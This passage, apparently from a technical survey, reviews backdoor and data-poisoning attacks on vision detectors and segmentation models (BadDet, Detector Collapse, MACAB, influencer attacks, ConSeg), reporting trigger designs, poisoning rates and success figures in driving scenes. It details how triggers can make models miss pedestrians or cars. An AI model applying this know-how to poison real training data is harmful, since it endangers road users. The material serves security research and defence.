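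In effect, the generation attack adds a new kind of object to the dataset. The object always looks like a chessboard, its box is always the same size, and hardly any clean images train the model to ignore it. In the disappearance attack, the trigger has to suppress the detection of people, who vary in size, pose and clothing, while the clean images keep training the model to detect them.

The proposal stage may also make disappearance attacks harder, though the experiments did not test this. Many proposals overlap each person, and a disappearance attack must suppress all of them, whereas a generation attack needs only one proposal on the trigger to score well. If 20 proposals covered a person and the trigger had an independent 95% chance of suppressing each, it would suppress all 20 only 36% of the time. Real proposals on the same person share features and tend to fail together, so the actual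 chance of suppressing them all is higher.

A trigger could also make a detector miss a person by covering them up. To test for this, Chan and colleagues ran clean models on images of people with the same triggers, and the models missed fewer than 5% of them. The backdoor therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect.

BadDet also tested different poisoning rates and triggers on Faster R-CNN with VOC. The poisoning rate strongly affected all four attacks, and larger triggers made generation and disappearance more effective. Regional misclassification still worked reasonably well with a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels. Every attack except disappearance worked with the trigger blended in at 10% strength, which makes it almost invisible. Pictures of a Pokéball, a sun or a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard.

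When "sheep" replaced "person" as the target class, the generation attack still reached 98.7%, but the disappearance attack dropped to 37.2%. An attacker can delete only the sheep in the dataset, and the poisoning rate in that test was 1%. This suggests that in a driving dataset, cars and pedestrians are easier to hide than rare classes such as trams.

The trigger's position made little difference as long as it had also varied during training. With triggers at random places on the object, disappearance reached 67.8%, against 67.3% with the fixed corner. Attacks trained with the trigger at only one position were weaker when it appeared elsewhere. In *DETOUR*'s experiments on DETR, a BadNets-style disappearance attack fell from 97% at the trained position to an average of 16% across the image, and generation fell from 100% to 27%.

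### Objects that keep their true class

A detector can still report an object's true class when the ASR for misclassification is high. *BadDet+* repeated the regional attack on COCO and measured how often the detector reported the true class alongside the false one. On Faster R-CNN, the false class appeared on 99.5% of triggered objects and the true class remained on 44.7%. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, the true class remained on 75.9%. When Faster R-CNN was tested on traffic signs, the true class remained on 86%, or 98% when the trigger's position varied.

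Duplicates like these can arise because the detector can assign different classes to different proposals on one car, and non-maximum suppression normally compares only boxes of the same class. A car reported as both "car" and "person" is a less serious failure than a car reported only as "person", because the planner still receives the correct detection. Raising the poisoning rate to 100% did not remove the duplicates on Faster R-CNN.

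The ASR of 99.5% is far above the 62.8% in the original experiment, but *BadDet+* left out objects whose shorter side was under about 40 pixels, and Chan and colleagues attribute their lower figures on COCO to small objects.

*BadDet+* also tested a broader version of the original disappearance attack by deleting the annotations of triggered objects of any class. The attack succeeded on 39.7% of objects with Faster R-CNN and 35.1% with FCOS, but on 97.4% with DINO, a detection transformer. This fits the explanation based on overlapping proposals, because DINO learns to make one prediction per object, which leaves the trigger fewer boxes to suppress.

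*BadDet+* makes disappearance reliable on the older designs by changing the training loss. For every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object, it adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p rises with the model's confidence in the true class. The penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.99, so even one confident box adds heavily to the loss. With this change, disappearance on Faster R-CNN reached 98.5%.

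### Fine-tuning on clean data

Chan and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors survive when a developer trains the model further. They trained models on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images.

| Attack | ASR after fine-tuning, Faster R-CNN | ASR after fine-tuning, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 18.1% | 17.6% |
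| Global misclassification | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Disappearance | 63.0% | 50.9% |

Generation hardly suffered. Disappearance had reached 80.0% and 57.4% on COCO before fine-tuning, so it lost some strength but remained dangerous. Misclassification mostly failed.

Chan and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the two datasets' classes. In VOC, the television class also includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label only 5% of televisions as people, but 38% of cars. Cars look much the same in any dataset, so the low averages may understate the risk for a driving company that fine-tunes on street scenes.

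A much smaller amount of clean data helped less. When *BadDet+* fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images from the original dataset, the regional attack remained a significant threat in most cases. The original *BadDet* paper also proposes Detector Cleanse, a defence that checks images for triggers while the detector is in use.

### What the attacks would require of a mask

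None of these experiments included a mask head, so the following is inference from how Mask R-CNN trains.

A generation attack would need a false mask as well as a false box. In Cityscapes, the attacker would have to draw the outline of a person around the trigger. If the outline always had the same shape and position relative to the trigger, the mask head would learn it easily, and the model would probably predict a convincing person-shaped mask on an empty road.

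In both misclassification attacks, the attacker could leave the masks unchanged. A lorry relabelled as a person would train the "person" mask output to produce lorry-shaped masks, so the outline should stay roughly correct even though the class is wrong. If the detector reports both classes, the model would produce two masks over the same pixels.

To make a person disappear, the attacker would have to delete that person's whole annotation, including the mask, so the mask head would learn nothing from that person. The backdoor would not need to affect the mask head, because a person whose box disappears at test time would lose the mask too. A person whose box survives would keep a normal mask.

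### Detector Collapse: failure across the whole scene

Three of the four attacks in *BadDet* cause errors only near the trigger. Zhang and colleagues wanted a trigger anywhere in the image to disable the detector completely. Their attacker controls training and leaves every annotation correct, but adds a second loss that applies only to images with the trigger and produces the malicious behaviour. An algorithm keeps rebalancing the two losses so that neither task dominates training.

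The attack has two versions, SPONGE and BLINDING. SPONGE fills the output with false objects. Its loss raises the "object" scores throughout the image, which in Faster R-CNN are the scores of the region proposal network. It also raises the class confidences, so that more boxes pass the confidence filter, and shrinks the boxes, so that fewer overlap and non-maximum suppression discards fewer of them. BLINDING does the opposite by pushing all regions towards "background" and spreading the class probabilities so that no class scores highly.

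On COCO, the trigger lowered a clean Faster R-CNN model's mAP from 58.1 to 53.8 by covering part of the image. On images with the trigger, the model backdoored with SPONGE scored 0.8 and the one backdoored with BLINDING scored 14.2. The two backdoored models still scored 56.1 and 56.5 on clean images.

In the same test, the generation attack from *BadDet* lowered mAP to 33.8. A false person in each image can affect only one of 80 classes, and can therefore lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. Something else must have gone wrong in that model, so the comparison probably overstates the older attack's effect on mAP.

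SPONGE also slows the detector. On a fast graphics card, Faster R-CNN took 754 milliseconds per triggered image instead of 77. A car at 50 km/h travels 10.5 metres in that time, instead of about one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to non-maximum suppression, which compares boxes in pairs. They call its running time factorial, but it grows only with the square of the number of boxes.

SPONGE would probably also work on Mask R-CNN, which shares the proposal stage. False objects could push real vehicles out of the 100 highest-scoring boxes, leaving them without masks.

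To make the backdoor work in the real world, Zhang and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on scenes into which an image generator had edited many slightly different pictures of a basketball. A real basketball then triggered the backdoor in 76% of video frames across a range of camera angles and in 75% across distances of 1 to 5 metres, compared with 52% and 35% for the printed chessboard. These distances are short for traffic, since a car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds.

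Scene-wide attacks also undermine defences designed for local ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) that *ODSCAN* narrows its search by assuming that a trigger affects objects near it and turns one particular class into another. Neither assumption holds for Detector Collapse.

### AnywhereDoor: choosing the effect later

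In all of these attacks, the attacker decides before training what the trigger will do. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose the backdoor's effect while the model is in use. The attacker again controls training, and half of the images in each training batch carry a trigger.

A small second network generates the triggers. The attacker gives it two lists, one of classes to remove and one of classes to generate. To turn people into buses, the attacker selects "person" in the first list and "bus" in the second. Learning every effect separately would take 384 triggers for VOC's 20 classes and 6,324 for COCO's 80. With the two lists, the model needs to learn only 42 patterns for VOC or 162 for COCO, and how they combine.

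The trigger is a 30-by-30-pixel patch that repeats across the whole image and changes each colour value by at most 5% of its range. Repetition matters for detectors with a proposal stage, because each proposal would contain only a fragment of a single pattern spread over the full image.

On VOC, a Faster R-CNN with this backdoor scored 53.1 mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) on clean images, against 55.9 for a clean model. The attacker could remove all objects with 97.5% success, remove one chosen class with 86.2% and turn one chosen class into another with 80.6%. On COCO, the success rates of the two class-specific attacks fell to 54.1% and 58.0%.

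Some of these success rates are easier to reach than they seem. Lu and colleagues describe hundreds of possible class changes but tested targeted misclassification on five classes, which allows only 20 such changes. For object generation (88.8% on VOC), one extra box anywhere in the image counts as a success. In the attack that misclassifies all objects (97.8%), an object that vanishes also counts as a success.

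A repeating pattern over the whole image is also hard to produce on a road, because the attacker would need access to the camera's lens or data stream. A chessboard sticker or a basketball only has to be placed in the scene. Lu and colleagues also note that their backdoor cannot change the size or position of real objects. The Guangzhou team had reported such changes for Mask R-CNN in 2018.

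## Poisoned images with correct annotations

A developer who compares the training images with their annotations should catch most of the attacks described so far. BadDet's disappearance attack removed people's boxes in 20% of the images. Someone who checked 20 images at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one with a missing box, and the chessboard in the corner would suggest that the omission wasn't an ordinary mistake. Resized boxes are harder to spot by eye, but a second annotator who redrew them would expose the difference.

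In *Mirage*, a study of laser-scanner detectors, Parsons and Li (2026) consider it implausible that an attacker could alter annotations. They argue that annotations made outside a driving company go through reviews designed to flag the resulting inconsistencies, and that annotations made within the company give an attacker no opportunity to tamper with them. They probably overstate how well reviews work when only a few images are poisoned. But even a perfect review of the annotations would not stop an attacker who leaves them all correct.

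### Patches in the background

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, made detectors lose or invent objects without changing any annotations. Their method exploits the fact that a detector also learns from the unannotated parts of an image. For a disappearance attack, they scatter five small patches of random noise over the background of each poisoned image, outside every annotated box. Proposals around a patch are therefore correctly labelled as background during training, and the model learns to associate the patch with background. When the patch later appears in the middle of a car, the "object" score there drops.

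In a generation attack, the attacker puts the patch in the centre of correctly annotated objects of one class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class and predicts an object of that class wherever the patch appears.

All the training examples are correctly annotated in both cases. The model generalises wrongly because the patch appears in only one kind of place. The disappearance attack works on objects of any class, since it links the patch to the background and not to people or cars.

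Cheng, Hu and Cheng only paste patches onto images, which requires no knowledge of the model. Parsons and Li mistakenly describe this method as feature collision. In feature collision, the attacker adjusts an image until its internal features resemble those of another class, which requires knowledge of the network that extracts the features.

Four detectors were trained on the 118,000 training images of COCO 2017 and tested on its 5,000 validation images. The mAP figures are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and all figures are percentages.

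| | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model, clean mAP | 44.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| Disappearance, poisoning rate | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Disappearance, clean mAP | 43.6 | 53.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Disappearance, ASR | 93.5 | 85.9 | 50.7 | 77.0 |
| Generation, poisoning rate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Generation, clean mAP | 43.4 | 53.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Generation, ASR | 99.1 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 91.9 |

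mAP on clean images fell by less than one point in every case. The trigger alone made unpoisoned models miss 1.6% to 6.6% of the objects, so the backdoor accounts for most of the disappearances.

The paper's abstract reports an ASR of more than 92% at a poisoning rate of 5%, which is the result for disappearance on YOLOv3 (92.6%, with a clean mAP of 43.9). At a rate of 1%, the ASR dropped to 43.9%. Faster R-CNN, the closest of the four models to Mask R-CNN, reached only 77.0% even with patches in every training image, a level of poisoning that only someone who supplies the whole dataset could achieve.

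The way Faster R-CNN samples its training examples may explain the difference. YOLOv3 learns from background all over the image, while Faster R-CNN's region proposal network learns from a sample of only 256 anchors per image. Five patches of 30 by 30 pixels cover about 1.5% of a 640 by 480 image, so only two to four of the sampled background anchors would be centred on a patch. Cheng, Hu and Cheng did not test this explanation.

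Their ASR for disappearance also leaves out many objects, because they counted only those that the same model had found without the trigger and that were at least five times as wide and as high as the patch. With a 30-pixel patch, an object must measure at least 150 pixels each way. For the camera in the earlier distance example, a car 1.5 m high is 150 pixels high at 10 m. Smaller patches also worked. A 10-pixel patch had an ASR of 97.9% on YOLOv3, but with every training image poisoned. At test time, the patch was always in the centre of the object, and *BadDet+* criticises earlier attacks in general for testing only one trigger position.

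A model trained on poisoned COCO images and tested on BDD100K, a dataset of street scenes, missed 97.5% of the triggered objects and detected nonexistent objects at 91.2% of the triggers. After fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images, the attack success rate was still above 90% for making objects disappear and close to 100% for generating false ones.

However, the generation attack would be harder to use on a common class such as cars. The target class was hair dryers, with toasters and scissors in further tests, and all three are rare in COCO. The attackers could put a patch on every hair dryer in the dataset by changing about 190 images, so the model was never trained on one without it. Doing the same for cars in Cityscapes would mean altering nearly every image. If the attacker marked only some of the cars, the model could learn what cars look like from the others and would rely less on the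 patch.

Parsons and Li provide some evidence that a backdoor can be planted by adding a trigger to a few correctly annotated cars. They optimised a cluster of 250 laser points to look strongly like a car to one detector, then attached it to cars in the training data of another, PointPillars. With a poisoning rate of 0.5%, PointPillars misclassified 73% of pedestrians and cyclists bearing the trigger as cars. The points were inserted digitally into laser scans, and no one seems to have repeated the test with camera images.

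The poisoned images in *Attacking by Aligning* have correct boxes and several conspicuous squares of noise. A copyright watermark worked about as well as the squares on YOLOv3, with an ASR of 99.4% when every image was poisoned. Reviewers might ignore a watermark on photographs from the web, but it would look out of place on images straight from a car's camera.

### MACAB: a different image after resizing

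*TransCAB* (2022), also known as MACAB ("model-agnostic clean-annotation backdoor"), describes another approach, in which the reviewer sees an image with correct annotations but the model trains on a different image.

The attack exploits the resizing step before training. Detectors usually work on images smaller than the originals, and a common resizing method calculates each new pixel from at most four old ones. If the image shrinks to a fifth of its width and height, most of the original pixels don't affect the result. The attacker can change the few that do, so that the original image looks normal but the resized one shows something else.

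In the main experiment, the small image shows a person wearing the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. The large image shows the same scene after an editing tool has removed that person, and its annotations are correct. After resizing, the person reappears without a box, so the model treats them as background. To make the model misclassify the person instead, the attacker puts a dining table in the same place in the large image and annotates it correctly. After resizing, the "dining table" box surrounds the person.

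The two images have to show the same scene. When the team hid the person in an unrelated photograph, the boxes no longer matched any of the objects. The disappearance attack also removed other people and bicycles from the output, and the misclassification attack failed almost completely.

This method needs very few poisoned images. The team poisoned 20 of 14,041 training images from PASCAL VOC, or 0.14%, and tested the models on videos of people wearing the shirt. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The ASR for disappearance on YOLOv4 depended heavily on which 20 images they used. It was 59% for one randomly chosen set and 94% for another. Sets with mostly front-facing people and an even spread of scenes reached 90% to 94%. The team got the idea for this selection rule from the better random set. The best set that follows the rule has exactly the same average ASR as that random set, so it probably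 doesn't independently confirm the rule.

Faster R-CNN misclassified the person most often, with an ASR of about 93% from the same number of images. *TransCAB* attributes this to Faster R-CNN's training, which balances object and background examples more evenly. That fits the suggestion that background patches are less effective on Faster R-CNN because it samples relatively little background.

A reviewer checking the annotations cannot detect this attack without looking at the images after resizing. The team also tested an existing detector of image-scaling attacks on 34 poisoned images, and its methods missed between 29% and 100% of them.

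Prevention is much easier, because the attacker has to know the size to which the developer will resize the images and the resizing method. The developer can defeat the attack by using an unusual input size or by first resizing each image to a random intermediate size. The usual way of training Mask R-CNN on Cityscapes would probably prevent it too. "Mask R-CNN" varied the image height at random between 800 and 1,024 pixels, and the originals are 1,024 pixels high, so there was little shrinking to exploit.

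### Triggers that are hard to see

Three other attacks use triggers that are difficult or impossible to notice, but all three change the annotations.

Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, trained a small network to add a faint disturbance inside an object's box. The "mask" in the title restricts the disturbance to that box and is not a segmentation mask. Shin limited the change to 0.02 for Faster R-CNN, which is 2% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shin deleted the boxes of triggered objects, changed their class or added boxes for objects that did not exist. In the disappearance attack, if two boxes overlapped, both had to be deleted, because the model would otherwise receive contradictory examples. This rule could delete the boxes of a whole row of parked cars.

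On Faster R-CNN, the disappearance attack succeeded in 98.3% of cases, the misclassification attack in 95.0% and the generation attack in 87.1%. In the worst case, mAP on clean images fell from 75.3 to 74.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Someone reviewing the dataset would see photographs that look untouched but have missing, wrong or extra boxes. But Shin assumes that the attacker trains the model before delivering it, so the victim might never see the dataset.

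*Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one trigger for training and another for the attack. The first is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which is hard to find in a dataset. A second network generates a visible pattern that activates the same backdoor, so finding one trigger does not reveal the other.

With 20% of COCO's training images poisoned, YOLOv5's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 54.7 on clean images to 8.5 with the invisible trigger and 16.4 with the visible one. A model trained without poisoning scored 56.6 on clean images, so the backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by about two points. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model scored 54.5 with the invisible trigger, practically the same as the unpoisoned model (54.6). Li and colleagues report these drops in mAP instead of an ASR. Overall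 mAP is more informative here than for BadDet's disappearance attack, because the trigger targets every class and not just people.

In this attack, the images would look normal to a reviewer, but the annotations would look wrong. Li and colleagues set the width and height of every box in the poisoned images to zero, so a simple program that rejects boxes with zero area would find them all.

The most recent of the three attacks, from *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna, 2026), makes a YOLOv7 mushroom detector identify the deadly *Amanita phalloides* as an edible species. The attack uses Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines an object when given a point or a box, to find the exact shape of each mushroom. It then places a circle in the mushroom's centre, in the mushroom's most common colour. It keeps the bounding box in the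 annotation but changes the class from the deadly species to the edible one.

The backdoored model found all triggered mushrooms and assigned them to the edible species. Its overall mAP on clean images remained at about 95%, but precision fell from 86.4% to 81.7%. Precision for the edible species fell from 77.7% to 64.2%, so a developer who looked at each class separately could have noticed the drop. A reviewer might miss the circle, and might also miss the wrong class because it takes an expert to tell the species apart. A wrong class would be easier to notice in a street scene, where anyone can tell a pedestrian from a car.

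### Which attacks could work on Mask R-CNN

Of these attacks, only *Attacking by Aligning* and MACAB would get past a reviewer who checks every annotation against the original image. Nobody appears to have published a test of either on Mask R-CNN or another instance-segmentation model.

The closest experiment to a clean-annotation attack on instance segmentation is a disappearance attack on Mask R-CNN in Zhang and Liang's defence paper, *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024). However, it altered the annotations by setting the size of the triggered object's box to zero. Work on semantic segmentation also relies on false annotations. According to *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), such attacks require changing the annotated class of some pixels. *ConSeg* (2025) uses a natural-looking trigger, such as a motorbike cut out of another image, but still alters the annotations to create the backdoor.

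The attack that makes objects disappear by placing patches in the background seems the most likely to carry over to Mask R-CNN, because Mask R-CNN learns to recognise background in the same way as Faster R-CNN. The attacker would not have to change any masks. If a triggered car were detected anyway, its mask might have a hole where the patch is, because some training proposals extend beyond a car and include a patch next to it, and the correct mask marks the patch's cells as empty. For a 30-pixel patch on a car 150 pixels wide, the hole would be about 6 cells wide in the 28-cell mask.

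With correct annotations, generation would probably produce a less convincing mask than an attack that puts the same false outline around every trigger. The annotated objects vary in outline and size, and the model can't infer either from the patch. If the patch appears on an empty road, the model might report a car but give it a shapeless mask.

### Changing an object's size

None of these attacks would change the size of a detected vehicle, unlike ShrinkBox, which used resized annotations, and the 2018 attack on Mask R-CNN. If the annotations are correct, a proposal that fits the whole car has size targets of 0 whether or not the trigger is present, so the box head never learns to shrink the box.

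Putting the trigger only on small, distant cars would not help, because the size targets are relative to the proposal.

The resizing trick from MACAB might make a size attack possible. The original image would show a small car with a correct box and mask. The resized image would show a larger car with the trigger, so the same box and mask would be too small. This attack is untested, and the precautions that stop MACAB should also stop it.

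## Triggers that change masks across a street scene

All the attacks described so far target models that report separate objects. A semantic-segmentation model reports only pixels. For each pixel of the image, it outputs a probability for every class. The annotation is a grid of the same size with one class in each cell, and training minimises the average class loss over all N pixels:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p_i(y_i)

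Here y_i is the annotated class of pixel i, and p_i(y_i) is the probability that the model assigns to that class.

An attacker can make Mask R-CNN miss a car by deleting the car's annotation from the training data. This doesn't work on a semantic-segmentation model, because training usually skips pixels without a class, so the attacker has to give the car's pixels another class. If that class is "road", the poisoned model misses the car and also marks its place as free road, whereas Mask R-CNN would output nothing there.

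The error can also affect only part of an object. A semantic-segmentation model classifies each pixel, so it can label half a car as road, whereas a false class in Mask R-CNN applies to the whole object.

Papers on these attacks therefore usually define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of the attacked class's pixels that the model assigns to the target class. Near objects affect this rate most because they cover more pixels. In the earlier camera example, a car's box measures 200 by 100 pixels at 15 m and 50 by 25 at 60 m. With one car at each distance, an attack that erased only the near car would have an ASR of about 94%, and one that erased only the far car would have an ASR of about 6%.

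### The fine-grained attack

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, define the false annotation with an attack matrix A. It has one row and one column for each class, and each row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. If A_ij = 1, pixels of true class i get class j in the poisoned annotation. With three classes, this matrix turns cars into road:

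| True class | car | road | sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose five neighbouring pixels show sidewalk, road, car, car and road. The 1 in the "sidewalk" row is in the "sidewalk" column, so the first pixel keeps its class. The 1 in the "car" row is in the "road" column, so the third and fourth pixels change to road. The poisoned annotation is therefore sidewalk, road, road, road, road.

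The attack by Li and colleagues turns every car in the image into road. It cannot single out one car because the matrix contains only classes, although they describe the attack as object-level.

The experiments used ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, rather than driving images. The main example turned people into palm trees, with a poisoning rate of nearly 20%. One trigger was a black line 8 pixels wide. The other was a wall, which is a semantic trigger, meaning an object that already appears in the scene. The wall trigger required no changes to the images, only false annotations for every image that contained both a wall and a person. The table gives percentages. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the overlap between predicted and annotated pixels, calculated for each class and then averaged.

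| Model | Honest model, clean mIoU | Line trigger, clean mIoU | Line trigger, ASR | Wall trigger, clean mIoU | Wall trigger, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 77.9 | 35.2 | 71.9 |
| DenseASPP | 37.3 | 37.3 | 83.2 | 36.8 | 76.1 |
| DANet | 38.3 | 39.2 | 81.9 | 37.7 | 75.8 |

The honest models never labelled a person as a palm, so the backdoor accounts for the whole success rate.

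Li and colleagues also tried a matrix that turns all classes into "wall", at a poisoning rate of 10%. The line trigger succeeded on more than 99% of pixels, while the semantic trigger succeeded on only 51% to 72% and lowered clean mIoU by about 3 points. They argue that semantic triggers are harder for networks to memorise, which is plausible because walls vary far more than a black line does.

An annotation contractor could carry out the wall attack, since it requires no access to the images. However, walls are so common that the backdoor would also activate in ordinary use. The stable scores on clean images are weak evidence against this, because people are only one of the 150 classes in ADE20K's standard benchmark.

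### A trigger on the road

In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, presented at ICLR 2024, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) made cars disappear with a trigger placed elsewhere in the scene. They pasted a small Hello Kitty picture onto a surface such as the road or a wall, and relabelled all car pixels as road. The picture measured 55 by 55 pixels in a 512 by 1,024 image, or about 0.6% of the area. The attacker supplies training data but doesn't control the training.

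This works because segmentation models use context. A patch of grey paint in the middle of a van's side can look just like tarmac, so the model needs information from further away to classify it. DeepLabV3 gets some of this information from atrous convolutions, which combine cells that lie several steps apart. As *ConSeg* writes it, the output at position i is

y[i] = Σ_k x[i + r·k] w[k]

where x is the feature map, w the filter weights and r the spacing. A filter of 3 by 3 cells with r = 1 reaches one cell to each side. In DeepLabV3's standard configuration, the widest spacing is 18 cells of 16 pixels, so the filter reaches 288 pixels to each side. The model also averages the features of the whole image and passes the result to every position. PSPNet, another segmentation model, pools features over large areas, and SegFormer, a transformer, compares distant positions directly.

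The features used to classify a car pixel can therefore contain information about a picture on the road. In the poisoned images, the Hello Kitty picture is the only reliable sign that car pixels should be labeled road, so training strengthens the connections that carry information about it.

### Near triggers and random labels

In the baseline attack, the trigger appears at a random place outside the cars. Lan and colleagues propose two changes to the training data that make the backdoor stronger.

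Nearest Neighbor Injection puts the trigger at the permitted position where its centre is closest to a car pixel, excluding positions more than 60 pixels away. The model can then learn the connection between the trigger and the car from features that lie near each other.

Pixel Random Labeling leaves the trigger at a random place but relabels 50,000 randomly chosen pixels outside the cars, almost a tenth of the image. Each pixel gets a random class from those present in the same image. Lan and colleagues argue that the model has to consider the whole scene to predict such labels, and so learns to use distant information. *ConSeg* objects that they don't explain the rationale for this method, but an ablation gives their argument some support. Relabelling the pixels with one fixed class, or with no class, made the attack weaker. Classes drawn from the whole dataset helped less than classes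 from the same image.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. Each distance is the number of pixels from the trigger's centre to the nearest car pixel at test time.

| Poisoning rate | Method | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Baseline | 27.7 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| 1% | Nearest Neighbor | 54.9 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
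| 1% | Random Labeling | 66.9 | 68.7 | 67.2 | 65.2 |
| 5% | Baseline | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| 5% | Nearest Neighbor | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 5% | Random Labeling | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| 15% | Baseline | 82.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| 15% | Nearest Neighbor | 94.6 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| 15% | Random Labeling | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

Nearest Neighbor Injection helps only when the trigger is also near a car at test time. Beyond 90 pixels it does worse than the baseline, probably because the model has learned to associate the trigger with a position next to the car. Random labels make distance almost irrelevant. With them, poisoning 5% of the training set, or about 149 images, gives roughly the same ASR as poisoning 20%, or 595 images, with the baseline. When Lan and colleagues combined the two methods at a 5% rate, the ASR was 94.2% for near triggers but only 46.3%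 at 120 to 150 pixels.

However, a reviewer or a simple program could easily find the random labels, because people draw the outlines in Cityscapes as closed shapes and 50,000 scattered pixels of the wrong class would stand out.

Trigger size matters more than distance. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the baseline attack reached 73% with the 55-pixel trigger, 14% with a 30-pixel trigger and under 1% with a 25-pixel one. The result also depends on the attacked class. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the baseline attack made the model label 93% of sidewalk pixels as road, compared with 75% of person pixels and 64% of rider pixels.

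Evidence on whether the trigger works better on the car is mixed. Lan and colleagues found practically no difference, with an ASR of 61.8% when the trigger could overlap the cars and 62.1% when it could not. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, which optimises its triggers, moving the trigger off the car lowered the ASR from 94% to 70%.

### How reliable the influencer results are

Lan and colleagues report that the attack hardly affects clean images. DeepLabV3 had a clean mIoU of 73.6 without poisoning and between 72.5 and 73.4 with it. In all 18 combinations of method and poisoning rate in their main comparison, the clean mIoU is exactly 2.00 points higher than the mIoU for the other classes on triggered images. Two separately measured scores are very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time, so the clean results need independent confirmation.

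*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026), a paper on repairing backdoored segmentation models, partly checks Lan and colleagues' results. It repeats several attacks on Cityscapes at a poisoning rate of 10%, with cars as the attacked class and road as the target. On DeepLabV3+, a later version of DeepLabV3, the influencer attack had a success rate of 88.6% with near triggers and 97.4% with random labels. Lan and colleagues had reported 87.1% and 95.1% at the same rate, so the success rates on this type of model seem reliable. However, benign mIoU fell further than they had reported, averaging 73.3 over eight attacks, including several other types, against 78.7 for a clean model.

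Results for SegFormer differ widely. Lan and colleagues reported 95.9% and 97.9% at a 10% rate and credited the transformer's access to the whole image. Brosch and Maag measured 26.4% and 28.7% with a much larger SegFormer, but it is unclear whether size explains the gap. Access to distant context may be necessary for this attack, but it evidently doesn't guarantee success.

Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a sheet 84 cm square and placed it on roads, trees and posts. Over 265 video frames, the ASR was 60.2% for the baseline, 63.5% for near triggers and 64.3% for random labels. Random labels beat the baseline by 23 points on Cityscapes at the same poisoning rate, but by only 4.1 points in these videos. The team scored the video frames against a clean model's predictions, not human annotations.

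### Choosing the class with the trigger's position

In the influencer attack, the attacker must choose before training which class will disappear. The object-free backdoor attack, published by Mao and colleagues in 2023, lets the attacker choose later. According to Brosch and Maag, training varies both the attacked class and the trigger's position, while the target class stays fixed. If the target class is road, the attacker can make the model label a bus or a car as road by putting the trigger on that object.

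This flexibility seems to make the attack less successful. Lan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 60.1% for the object-free attack on DeepLabV3 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Brosch and Maag obtained 60.8% on DeepLabV3+ and 45.3% on SegFormer. The attacker must also put the trigger on the target itself, which is harder on a road than placing it nearby.

### ConSeg and natural context

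A Hello Kitty picture is easy to notice in a street scene, while a natural trigger such as a wall is harder for the model to learn. *ConSeg* aims for a trigger that is inconspicuous but still has a high success rate. The attacker cuts an object, such as a motorbike, out of one training image along its annotated outline and pastes it into others with its correct annotation. The attacker then relabels the pixels of the attacked class, as in the fine-grained attack.

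*ConSeg* adds a step to the relabelling, based on the observation that a model learns which classes occur together. A solid patch of "road" in the shape of a rider does not fit what the model has learned from clean images. The attacker therefore finds the five classes that most often appear with the target class and assigns four random pixels of the relabelled area to each. For road in Cityscapes, these classes are background, sidewalk, car, person and terrain.

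The experiments shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, so the 20 pixels can cover a sizable part of a small object. A rider measuring 40 by 120 pixels in an original Cityscapes image would shrink to 5 by 30, and the 20 pixels would cover at least an eighth of the rider.

The average ASR over six models, at a poisoning rate of 10%, was as follows (in percent):

| Attack | Cityscapes, rider to road | BDD100K, person to sidewalk |
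|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 84.1 | 80.8 |
| Influencer | 98.5 | 87.7 |
| *ConSeg* | 98.1 | 97.6 |

*ConSeg* clearly beats the fine-grained attack on both Cityscapes and BDD100K. It does about as well as the influencer attack on Cityscapes and better on BDD100K. Part of its lead over the fine-grained attack probably comes from the trigger, because the same pasted motorbike is easier to recognise than buildings that differ from scene to scene. The added context labels also improved results in a separate comparison where nothing else changed. Success hardly varied with one to three co-occurring classes but rose noticeably with four and five.

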